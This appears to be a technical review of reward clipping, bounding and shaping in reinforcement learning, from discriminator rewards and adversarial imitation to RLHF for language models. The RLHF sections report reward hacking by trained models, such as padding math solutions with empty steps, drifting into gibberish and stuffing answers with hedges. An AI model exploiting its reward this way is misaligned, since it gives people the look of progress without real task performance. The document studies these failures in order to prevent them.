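When a reward model starts training at the same time as the agent, its early rewards are mostly noise. Clipping those rewards helped a lot in one experiment, where an agent had to learn distinct skills, but it made little difference in most others. The choice of formula for turning the network's output into a reward has usually mattered more than clipping.

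### The noise loop

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that gather information for a network called a discriminator. The discriminator guesses a label from that information, and the agent's reward depends on the probability the discriminator gives to the right label. In one task, the agent moves a 4×4-pixel window over a cluttered 60×60-pixel image, and the discriminator has to name the handwritten digit in the image.

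Early in training, each network holds the other back:

1. The untrained discriminator guesses almost at random, so the reward hardly depends on where the agent looks.
2. The agent therefore doesn't learn to look at the digit.
3. The discriminator trains on views that contain little of the digit, so it improves slowly and its rewards stay noisy.

To measure how much this loop harms learning, Li and colleagues took a discriminator from a finished run, froze it and used it to reward a new agent. The new agent learned faster and reached a higher accuracy than an agent whose discriminator was still learning. Li and colleagues call this set-up "reward hacking", but that term usually means that an agent exploits errors in its reward, whereas here the experimenters gave the agent a better reward.

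This differs from the Atari results of Ibarz and colleagues, where frozen reward models never produced significantly better agents and sometimes produced much worse ones. The difference is probably because the agent in the digit task doesn't know the right label. It can only push the discriminator towards the right answer by finding parts of the digit, so it has little opportunity to exploit the discriminator's errors.

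### Why a logarithm amplifies errors

Let *q* be the probability that the discriminator gives to the right label, and *p* the probability of guessing that label by chance, which is 0.1 for ten equally common digits. The usual reward, log *q* − log *p*, is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive when *q* is higher. Li and colleagues consider the more general reward g(*q*) − g(*p*), where g can be any increasing function.

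Now let *q*\* be the probability that an ideal discriminator would give to the right label after seeing the same things, and let δ = *q* − *q*\* be the actual discriminator's error. A second-order Taylor expansion gives the resulting error in the reward:

$$g(q) - g(q^*) \approx g'(q^*)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(q^*)\,\delta^2$$

For the logarithm, g′ is 1/q\* and g″ is −1/q\*². If the discriminator's errors average zero and are symmetric, then

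$$\text{average reward error} \approx -\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]}{2\,q^{*2}} \qquad\qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\delta)}{q^{*2}} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\delta^2)}{4\,q^{*4}}$$

Both become very large when *q*\* is small. With the linear function g(*q*) = *q*, the second derivative is zero and the error in the reward is just δ, which has mean zero and variance Var(δ).

Li and colleagues checked the assumption about δ by comparing a learning discriminator with a pretrained one on 1,000 test images at four stages of training. The errors averaged about zero and were nearly symmetric, except at the very beginning. They checked only digit recognition and assumed the same holds for their other tasks.

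Suppose *q* is 0.05 too high half of the time and 0.05 too low the other half. The exact errors in the reward are then:

| Ideal probability *q*\* | Log reward, average error | Log reward, standard deviation | Linear reward, average error | Linear reward, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.14 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | −0.002 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.05 |

These numbers make the linear reward's advantage look larger than it is, because the two rewards have different scales. As the discriminator goes from chance to certainty, the logarithmic reward rises by 2.3 and the linear reward by 0.9. Relative to that rise, the standard deviation of the logarithmic reward is 24% when *q*\* is 0.1 and 2.4% when it is 0.9, while that of the linear reward is 5.6% in both cases. The linear reward is therefore less noisy early in training, when the discriminator is unsure and the loop does the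 most harm, but noisier once the discriminator is confident.

### Raising negative rewards to zero

The reward that Li and colleagues recommend is also clipped from below:

$$r = \max(q - p,\ 0)$$

They reason that what the agent observes depends on the label, so an ideal discriminator should rarely give the right label less than its chance probability. If *q* is below *p*, the discriminator is probably wrong. With ten labels, the possible rewards look like this:

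| *q* | log *q* − log *p* | The same, clipped at 0 | *q* − *p* | The same, clipped at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −4.61 | 0 | −0.099 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −1.61 | 0 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

As long as the ideal reward isn't negative, clipping at zero can't make any single error larger, but it can introduce a bias. If *q*\* is 0.1 and *q* is either 0.05 or 0.15, the linear rewards are −0.05 and 0.05, which average to the correct value of 0. After clipping, they are 0 and 0.05, which average to 0.025. The standard deviation falls by half, but the agent receives a little undeserved reward wherever the discriminator's output is uncertain. That might encourage it to explore, although Li and colleagues didn't test this.

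### Three tasks, three runs each

Li and colleagues also tested their reward on two other tasks. In the first, called skill discovery, the agent receives one of 128 labels at random and takes 20 steps through a grid of four rooms. The discriminator guesses the label from the agent's final position, so the agent earns the most by ending in a different place for each label. In the second, a humanoid robot walks around a table to count objects that may be hidden behind larger ones.

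The number of skills learned is 2 raised to the average of log₂(*q*/*p*). If the discriminator always gave the right label a probability of one half, the agent would have learned 64 skills. The agent can reach only 103 positions in 20 steps, so it can learn at most 103 skills.

The main experiments compared the clipped linear reward with a clipped logarithmic reward and with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Agents trained with the clipped linear reward learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy in digit recognition and counting. They also learned far more skills than the other agents. All results are averages of three runs.

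Li and colleagues then gave the digit agents a pretrained discriminator, and all three rewards worked about equally well. When the discriminator was still learning, the agent with the clipped linear reward came much closer to its pretrained result than the other two came to theirs. This is good evidence that the linear reward helps with digits because noise affects it less.

They didn't repeat that test for skill discovery, where the two formulas also give the agent different incentives. Suppose ten skills all end in the same place, so *q* is 0.1 for each of them. The logarithmic reward is then 2.5, more than half its maximum of 4.9, while the linear reward is 0.09 out of a maximum of 0.99. An agent with the logarithmic reward therefore has relatively less to gain by separating the ten skills, even if the discriminator is perfect.

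Because both the linear and the logarithmic rewards were clipped in these comparisons, the results say nothing about clipping itself. A separate experiment compared each reward with and without clipping:

| Task | Effect of clipping the log reward | Effect of clipping the linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fixed number of moves | Almost none | About 1% higher accuracy |
| Digits, agent decides when to stop | Almost none | About 1.5% higher accuracy |
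| Skill discovery | About 1.5 more skills | About 23 more skills |
| Object counting | About 3.5% lower accuracy | Almost none |

Clipping gives a large gain in only one of the eight comparisons, small gains in three, almost no effect in three, and a loss in one. I think Li and colleagues' conclusion that clipping is generally beneficial is therefore too strong.

The large gain is also hard to explain. With 128 labels, *p* is about 0.008, so clipping never changes the linear reward by more than 0.008. Clipping the logarithmic reward removed much larger penalties but added only 1.5 skills. Perhaps tiny penalties matter because the positive rewards are equally small at the start of training. The result comes from only three runs, so it would be worth repeating the experiment before relying on it.

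Reducing noise isn't enough by itself, either. Li and colleagues also tried g(*q*) = *q*⁶, which has little noise at low probabilities because it maps those below about 0.5 to values near zero. Agents learned worse with it than with the linear reward, presumably because they could no longer tell a poor view from a fairly good one.

None of these tasks has a separate true reward for grading the agent, so the results are accuracies and numbers of skills, not episode returns. Li and colleagues mention learning from human preferences as another case of the same loop but leave it to future work. Their floor would also be hard to apply to a reward model trained on comparisons, because no output value of such a model corresponds to "no better than chance".

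### Rewarding disagreement instead

The skill-discovery task comes from *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021), which had already described how an undertrained discriminator discourages exploration. When the agent enters a place it has never visited, the discriminator has no data about that place, so its predictions are poor. The agent gets a low reward and learns to stay where it has already been, even if the new place would have been ideal for a new skill. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022), a paper on teaching robots a range of movements, calls the same problem a "dead loop".

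Clipping removes the penalty for a bad guess, but the new place still earns nothing while familiar places earn something. Strouse and colleagues instead pay the agent a bonus, which they call DISDAIN. They train several discriminators and compute

$$\text{bonus} = \text{entropy of the average prediction} - \text{average entropy of the predictions}$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If there are two labels and two discriminators, then in an unfamiliar place one discriminator might give the labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5 for each label, which has an entropy of 0.69, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.33. The bonus is the difference, about 0.37. In a familiar place where the two skills overlap, both discriminators give 0.5 to each label and the bonus is zero. The bonus therefore rewards the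 agent for visiting places where the discriminators lack data, but not for making its skills hard to tell apart.

DISDAIN improved skill learning in the four rooms and across 57 Atari games more than general-purpose exploration bonuses did. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the clipped linear reward did almost as well in the four rooms with a single discriminator and no bonus to tune. They didn't compare the two on Atari. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out another weakness of DISDAIN. Once some skills have visited a place often enough for the discriminators to agree about it, the remaining skills get no bonus for going there.

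### Exploding rewards in imitation

The discriminator in adversarial imitation learning also trains alongside the agent. A common reward is −log(1−*D*), where *D* is again the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. This reward rises from 4.6 when *D* is 0.99 to 9.2 when *D* is 0.9999, and it has no upper limit.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that exploding gradients can ruin training when the policy is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in a given state. They ran three algorithms with deterministic policies 11 times each on three simulated robots. On average, more than 36% of the runs failed, with returns close to zero. Two algorithms with stochastic policies converged every time but needed about ten times as much experience.

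If a deterministic policy doesn't choose exactly the expert's action, it never takes that action. An ideal discriminator can then attribute the action to the expert with certainty, so *D* approaches 1 and the reward grows without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient used to update the policy can explode as the policy's randomness shrinks to zero. In the failed runs, the discriminator's estimates were very close to 1.

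They describe their remedy, CREDO, as clipping the reward at 5, but their pseudocode does not cap the agent's reward. Instead, before each discriminator update, it drops the expert's examples with a reward of 5 or more, which are those where *D* is at least 0.993. The discriminator is therefore not trained on examples it already classifies confidently as the expert's.

CREDO greatly reduced the number of failed runs with the algorithm SD3, which still learned about ten times faster than PPO. This result supports keeping the discriminator from becoming too confident, but it isn't evidence about clipping the agent's rewards, because Wang and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't include that step.

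They also try to explain why the reward log *D* − log(1−*D*) makes training more stable. It reaches any given limit at a higher value of *D* than the other reward does, so it should produce fewer extreme rewards. With their limit of 5, however, the two rewards reach it at 0.99331 and 0.99326, a difference that seems far too small to explain the improvement.

### Half a million imitation agents

The best evidence on clipping in adversarial imitation comes from Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues' *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying over 50 design choices, and graded the agents on the true reward. In one experiment with more than 120,000 agents, they chose the settings at random, including whether they clipped the reward and, if so, at what limit between 0.5 and 50.

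Clipping helped significantly with only one of the four reward formulas, FAIRL. It brought small gains with −log(1−*D*) and none with the other two, and the best overall configuration didn't use it. The FAIRL reward is −*x*e^*x*, where *x* is the discriminator's raw output, log *D* − log(1−*D*). This reward never exceeds 0.37, but at *x* = 5 it is −742, which a clipping limit of 10 would change to −10.

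These results describe agents with well-chosen settings. Orsini and colleagues compared the 95th percentile of scores for each option, which is roughly the score an engineer could expect after trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best. Clipping might still help someone who can't try several configurations, but this comparison wouldn't show it.

A smaller and more recent test also found no clear benefit. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a language model on school mathematics problems with a discriminator's output as the reward:

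| Range of the clipped reward | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% |
| −1 to 1 | 57% |
| −3 to 3 | 54% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% |
| −10 to 10 | 52% |
| No clipping | 58% |

The scores didn't rise or fall steadily as the clipping range widened, and training without clipping tied for the best result. The paper calls clipping a secondary choice once other measures, including a KL penalty and a store of past answers, have made training stable.

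Orsini and colleagues found that the choice of reward formula mattered more. The reward *x* worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, but −log(1−*D*) worked better with human demonstrations, which were available for only two tasks. They suspect this is because an agent trained on −log(1−*D*) minimises a bounded measure of the mismatch between its behaviour and the expert's. If the discriminator is ideal, this measure never exceeds log 2, whereas the measure for *x* can be infinite if the agent does a single thing that the expert never does. An agent may be unable to copy a person exactly, so a bounded measure could work better with human demonstrations. The bound applies to the overall mismatch, though, and the reward for a single step can still be arbitrarily large.

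Their results also support the view that episode length explains some of the differences between formulas. In tasks where episodes can end early, −log(1−*D*) did much better than the others, but this advantage disappeared when the agent also learned a reward for the state after the episode's end.

### A bounded reward found by search

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let a program look for a better formula. A language model combined existing reward functions into new ones, and the researchers trained agents on each candidate and measured how closely the agents' behaviour matched the expert's. After 200 candidates on a simplified version of Space Invaders, the best was

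$$r(x) = 0.5 \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)\,[\tanh(x) + 1]$$

Since 0.5 × [tanh(*x*) + 1] equals sigmoid(2*x*), this is just the product of two sigmoids, one steeper than the other. It always lies between 0 and 1:

| *x* | −log(1−*D*) | sigmoid(*x*) | sigmoid(2*x*) | Discovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
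| 1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

On Space Invaders, the normalised return was 12.5% higher with the new reward than with −log(1−*D*), the best of the older formulas. Chirra and colleagues then tested the new reward on two other simplified Atari games and five simulated robots, with 16 runs each. It clearly beat all four older formulas on the games. On the robots it had the highest average, but its median was slightly below that of the reward *x*.

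The advantage also depended on how the researchers constrained the discriminator. With spectral normalisation, agents trained on the new reward scored 0.80 on average over the three games, against 0.32 for −log(1−*D*). With no constraint, the new reward scored 0.80 and −log(1−*D*) scored 0.85. The new reward was ahead in three of the five conditions. Leaving out Space Invaders, the game used for the search, doesn't change which reward is ahead in any condition.

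Chirra and colleagues suggest that the upper and lower limits contribute to this success, but their follow-up experiment makes that doubtful as the main explanation. All three rewards stay between 0 and 1, yet agents trained on either sigmoid alone did worse than those trained on the product, with the ordinary sigmoid giving the worst results.

The reward at low values of *x* seems more important than the ceiling, since few training steps came near the ceiling. Most steps had values between −1 and 0, and some went down to about −2, where the agents' behaviour was close to random. The new reward gives almost nothing for those worst steps, while −log(1−*D*) still gives 0.13.

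An upper limit on the reward also made little difference in Wang and Li's experiments. The sigmoid and two other rewards between 0 and 1, *D*² and √*D*, did about as well as −log(1−*D*), which has no upper limit. The tasks may have been too easy to separate good formulas from excellent ones, since most agents trained with these rewards matched the expert.

Chirra and colleagues ran the search again on Space Invaders and got curves of nearly the same shape, and the same formula ranked in the top five in a search on Breakout. The shape is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one search. But they have no theoretical guarantee for it and haven't yet tried it on the full Atari games.

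## Does bounding the reward help in training language models?

Bounding a learned reward has prevented some severe failures in language-model training, but it has rarely produced a better model than stopping an unbounded run at the right time. Only one of the studies below also trained models on the true reward alone, and it added its bounded reward to the true one, so none of these studies shows that bounding closes the return gap.

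### A step reward that pays for padding

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, which provides a true reward for success. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding a learned reward to this success reward trains a better model. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, with PPO and two kinds of reward model. An outcome model estimates the chance that a finished solution is right, while a step model scores each step between 0 and 1.

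Adding the outcome model had almost no effect. The language model solved 30.57% of the problems in MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions, compared with 30.58% with the success reward alone. This is unsurprising because the outcome model estimates whether a solution is correct, which the program already determines exactly.

With the step model added, accuracy fell from 24.90% before training to 11.16% after one epoch (one pass through the training data). The language model had learned to write many short steps that did nothing, and eventually wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. In one case, a padded solution to a number-sequence problem earned a return of 146.42.

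The labelling method probably contributed. To label a step, a language model finished the solution eight times from that point, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A redundant step in a sound solution passes this test because the attempts can still succeed, so the labels did little to train the step model to score padding lower.

Each step's reward was already capped at 1, but the total reward had no limit because the language model could always write another step.

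### How Clip and Delta remove the gain

Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and then cuts off anything above zero:

$$r^{\text{clip}}_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next step's. In a solution with *K* steps,

$$r^{\text{delta}}_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ r_k & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

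The last step needs no score of its own because the success reward covers it. Here is a four-step solution with η = 0.7:

| | Plain score | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Step 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Step 4 (answer) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total with ten extra copies of step 2 | 11.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
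| Total with ten nonsense steps scoring 0.2 | 5.2 | −5.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the experiments, a correct answer added 5 to the total. With plain scores, the correct solution would earn 8.2, but a wrong answer with ten copies of step 2 would earn 11.2. With Clip, the copies add nothing and each nonsense step subtracts 0.5.

The subtraction matters more than the cap. If the software only capped scores at 0.7, each copy of step 2 would still earn 0.7, and ten copies would add 7 points. The subtraction makes the best possible step worth zero, so extra steps can't raise the total. Like any cap at zero, this creates a bias towards short solutions, although the success reward counteracts it when a problem needs several steps.

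With Delta, the intermediate scores cancel and the total is always the first step's score. But PPO credits each step with the rewards from that point on. By the formula in the paper's appendix, these add up to the step's own score plus the success reward, except at the final step, which gets only the success reward. A copy of step 2 just before the answer would get 0.8 more credit than answering at once, so Delta alone may still encourage some delay. Applying Clip first removes that incentive, because the copy's score becomes zero.

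Gao, Xu and colleagues also tested two older remedies, a fixed penalty per step and an average over steps, on artificially padded solutions. With either remedy, some kinds of padding could still score higher than the correct solution.

### What the scores show

The table gives the percentage of MATH problems solved. "Greedy" means the model always writes its most likely next token, and "sampled" means it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

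| Reward used in training | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success + outcome | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Success + step, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success + standardised step, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Success + standardised step, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Success + step with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Success + step with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
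| Success + step with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Standardising the step scores only delayed the collapse. Clip and Delta each prevented it for all five epochs. With both, greedy accuracy rose from 0.36 to 1.03 times that of the success-reward model.

The last 3% is weak evidence of an improvement. MATH has 5,000 test questions, so a score near 31% has a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points, and each method has only one reported score. Results on six models from the same family are more persuasive. Adding the step reward with Clip and Delta to the success reward raised sampled accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 points in all six models, while the change in greedy accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points.

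The paper names one exception to its claim of consistent improvement, the greedy accuracy of Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, but its appendix contains others. For example, the added reward lowered Qwen2-7B-Instruct's chance of solving a MATH problem within 16 attempts from 83.40% to 83.22%.

The results show that Clip and Delta can make a harmful extra reward harmless and perhaps slightly useful. But all of these models were also trained on the true reward throughout, so the results don't show how a model would do if trained on the bounded step reward alone.

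### Ceilings for chat models

No program can check whether a chat response is good, so training depends entirely on the learned reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of transforming this reward before training. They used the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma2-2B and two sets of human or AI preferences over chat responses, UltraFeedback-Binarized (about 33,000 examples) and HH-RLHF (about 43,000). The reward model picked the preferred response about 70% of the time on test data.

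One experiment replaced the learned reward *r* with min(*r*, *c*) for several ceilings *c* and trained for two epochs. Lower ceilings reduced reward hacking and raised the win rate against the starting model. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't state the win rates.

Without a fixed ceiling on the reward, the win rate tended to collapse once the average learned reward passed about 6. Engineers could set the ceiling below that threshold if they knew it, but finding it requires an independent judge of quality, which they would also need to decide when to stop training.

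A different kind of clipping limited rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average. After one epoch, the model trained this way won none of its comparisons, probably because the limits move. As the policy finds responses with higher learned rewards, the average rises and so does the upper limit, so the policy can keep increasing its reward.

### Where the reward flattens out

Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off gradually. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares the learned reward *r* of a response with the learned rewards of *M* reference responses from the starting model:

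$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{sigmoid}\left(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\right)$$

Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability, under the reward model, that the new response is preferred to the reference response. Subtracting the reference reward, called centring, also starts the policy near the steepest part of the curve.

The table compares PAR, using one reference, with two other functions of *x*, the learned reward minus the reference reward. One is a steeper sigmoid that starts late, 1/(1+e^(−3(x−3))), which Fu and colleagues tested as a contrast. The other is the log-sigmoid, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024).

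| *x* | PAR | Late, steep sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With PAR, raising the score from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. The late sigmoid gives almost no reward for early improvement and a large reward for reaching scores where the reward model may be inaccurate. Its values also stay between 0 and 1, but in the experiments it produced lower win rates at first and reward hacking later. Centred functions did better than the same functions without centring. One reference response worked about as well as ten, while a plain sigmoid with no reference did much worse.

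The log-sigmoid has a ceiling of zero but no floor, so bad responses lose a lot of reward and excellent ones gain little extra. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues designed it to combine several rewards. Suppose one response has centred rewards of 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another has 1 for each. Both sets of rewards add up to 2, but after the log-sigmoid the totals are −3.06 and −0.63, so the balanced response scores higher. The method's reference point is the 85th percentile of a bell curve fitted to the reference rewards, so its reward flattens out at a higher score than PAR's does.

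### Better endings, similar peaks

Fu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, to compare each chat model's responses on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with those of the starting model. The win rates below are percentages, corrected for response length. The "best checkpoint" is the stage of training with the highest win rate on a separate test set.

| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
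|---|---|---|
| Plain learned reward | 0.10 | 70.48 |
| Clipping with moving limits | 0.00 | 70.55 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56 | 72.24 |
| Average of five reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.67 | 70.03 |
| Rescaling by running minimum and maximum | 66.98 | 68.95 |
| PAR | 70.81 | 69.43 |

PAR was clearly the best choice for training a full epoch without checking performance along the way. With early stopping, the plain learned reward did just as well. PAR's final score is higher than the score of its supposed best checkpoint, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't raise peak performance, and say its advantage is that it allows more time to stop training.

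They claim in their abstract that PAR leads competing methods by at least 5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, but their full results show a lead of 3.8 points over minimum-maximum rescaling, or 4.4 without the length correction. The lead grew when they trained the three best methods for a second epoch, since only PAR kept a high win rate.

DeepSeek-V3's verdicts are a reasonable way to detect a collapse. After an epoch on the plain reward, one model answered a request for help with presentation slides on chip design with a stream of words about "celestial gardens". Fu and colleagues also gave the judge each test pair in both orders, which reduces any preference for the first or second response. But the judge is a language model rather than a person and may share some of the reward model's biases, so a lead of four points is weaker evidence than a fall to zero. Fu and colleagues didn't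 train a policy on the judge's verdicts, so their win rates don't measure a return gap either.

#### Why PAR might work

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic's task harder and lead to erratic updates. The critic did train more steadily with PAR. They also tested GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic and scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same prompt. With GRPO, even the plain reward caused no reward hacking, and PAR did only slightly better.

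The two theorems in the paper add less support. The first limits the variance of the return to at most 1/(1−γ)² when every reward lies between −1 and 1, but the experiments used γ = 1, for which this limit is infinite. The second shows that the sigmoid gives the least noisy updates among rewards whose average equals that sigmoid. In effect, this means that a preference probability is less noisy than a coin flip with the same probability. It doesn't show that the sigmoid is better than tanh or a simple ceiling.

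The KL penalty is also too weak to hold back an overrated response under PAR. Even with rewards between 0 and 1, the default penalty weight of 0.005 allows the best policy to make a response up to e^200 times as likely as it was before training. PAR therefore seems to slow down the search for overrated responses without changing the result of a long enough search, and Fu and colleagues expect hacking if training continues indefinitely.

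### Restraint while the reward model trains

Another approach is to discourage extreme rewards before the policy ever sees them. Training on comparisons can otherwise inflate rewards without improving their order. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add a penalty to that loss:

$$\lambda\left(\text{average reward of all responses in the batch}\right)^2$$

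This penalty limits the size of rewards less directly than the paper suggests, because it depends on the batch's average reward. A batch with rewards of 50 and −50 averages zero, so it incurs no penalty. In the paper's formula, the resulting update is proportional to each response's own reward, but differentiating the penalty gives an update that is proportional to the batch average and therefore the same for every response. Still, the reward model's internal representations varied less in size with the penalty than without it.

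They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on each kind of reward model and graded both policies with ArmoRM, a gold reward model. The gold score kept rising with the penalised reward model but stopped improving in the second half of training with the ordinary one. This is direct evidence that the penalty produced a better policy, although the ordinary policy levelled off rather than collapsing. They also report that, with larger reward models, the penalty raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 7% and shortened responses by 40%.

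In tests of the larger reward models with the strongest penalty, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard comparisons but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% to 70.0%).

Similar penalties have worked less well in other studies. Fu and colleagues tested one that sums the squares of the individual rewards, so rewards of 50 and −50 would both add to the penalty. It did not prevent the collapse, and the model's win rate after one epoch was zero. *BaseReward* (2025), on reward models for images and text, tested a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair but left it out of the recommended settings. Because these methods act only on the reward model's training data, the reward model can still give an extreme score to a new kind of response.

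### Ranks instead of scores

Small differences in reward can also cause problems, which a ceiling on the reward doesn't prevent. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If four equally good responses have learned rewards of 8.00, 8.01, 8.02 and 8.03, GRPO turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The policy then learns from whatever trivial feature caused the differences.

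Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity. In their example, a reward model scored correct answers to a question about Wimbledon winners anywhere from −1.3 to −19.3, and gave one wrong answer −18.8. Their remedy replaces scores with ranks:

1. Run the reward model four times on each response, each time with a random 2% of its internal units switched off. The spread of the scores estimates how uncertain the model is.
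2. For every pair of responses, calculate the probability that their rewards differ by less than a chosen amount.
3. Group responses so that this probability is high for every pair in a group.
4. Order the groups by average score and use each group's rank as the reward.

Scores of 8.4, 8.1, 3.0 and −20 might become 3, 3, 2 and 1. This also limits the effect of outliers, since a response scored at 500 would rank only one place above the next group.

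A simple case shows the advantage. Suppose good responses are worth 1 and bad ones 0, and the reward model adds noise spread evenly between −½ and ½. It then never ranks a bad response above a good one, but it almost never gives two responses of equal worth the same score. If an engineer treats differences smaller than ε as ties, the scores separate good from bad with probability 1 − ε²/2 and identify ties with probability ε(2 − ε). The average of these probabilities is at most 5/6, reached at ε = 2/3. A single threshold at ½ separates good from bad and identifies ties every time.

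The assumption about noise excludes the most dangerous kind of error, in which a worthless response outscores every good one by a wide margin. Bounding the reward still leaves that response ranked first.

#### Clipping against ranks

To test the method in training, Viswanathan and colleagues built preference data with a known flaw. Most pairs contained a correct response and an incorrect one. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both responses were equally correct, and the researchers marked the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly", as preferred. They trained reward models on these pairs, then used the rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, three times per condition.

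With 20% hedging pairs and plain scores, the policy became more accurate, then got worse as it filled its responses with hedges. Using ranks instead of plain scores largely prevented this. Clipping worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%. These results also show that GRPO doesn't protect against reward hacking in general, although it did well in the PAR experiments.

Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping sacrificed the reward for correctness. On a separate benchmark, their clipping baseline cut off the most extreme 20% of rewards. Once the policy gets most answers right, the wrong ones are rare and have the lowest rewards. Clipping could then raise the reward for a wrong answer to that of a weak correct one, while correct answers that hedge would still earn a bonus. They didn't test this explanation.

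They also trained on four widely used reward models, with two strengths of KL penalty, and tested each policy on mathematics and following precise instructions. Ranks did better than plain scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and no comparison showed a clear loss. This is a lenient test with three runs each. One policy trained on ranks failed badly in a single run. Such a failure also inflates the standard deviation, which makes the loss look insignificant.

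The paper compares ranks only with plain learned rewards. Its test questions have checkable answers, so a policy trained on those answers would have shown how much of the return gap remained. The method slows training by about 15%.

### A stronger KL penalty or several reward models

Halving every learned reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL penalty's weight, because only the ratio of the rewards to that weight matters. A ceiling shrinks only the highest rewards. In the earlier example with behaviours A, B and C, without a ceiling, any penalty strong enough to suppress the worthless C also keeps the policy from learning to choose A over B, so training hardly improves the average true reward. A ceiling of 1 allows a weaker penalty, which raised that average from 0.63 to 0.71.

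Experiments haven't yet shown such an advantage for language models. In the 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, and the similar peaks in the PAR experiments suggest that bounding does too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found this pattern with a different remedy, which trains a policy on scores from a grading checklist and leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria. Reward hacking decreased, but peak scores were tied with those from ordinary training.

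Using several reward models can protect training in a way that bounding a single model can't, because the models may score an overrated response differently. Suppose three models give response A rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and give response C 5, 0.3 and 0.1. C has the higher average, 1.8 to 0.8. Using the lowest score is more cautious and ranks A higher, 0.7 to 0.1. Clipping each score at 1 before averaging also works here, giving 0.8 for A and 0.47 for C.

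Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) concluded that such groups of models, called ensembles, help reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that they reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. If every model overrates C, the lowest score will be too high as well.

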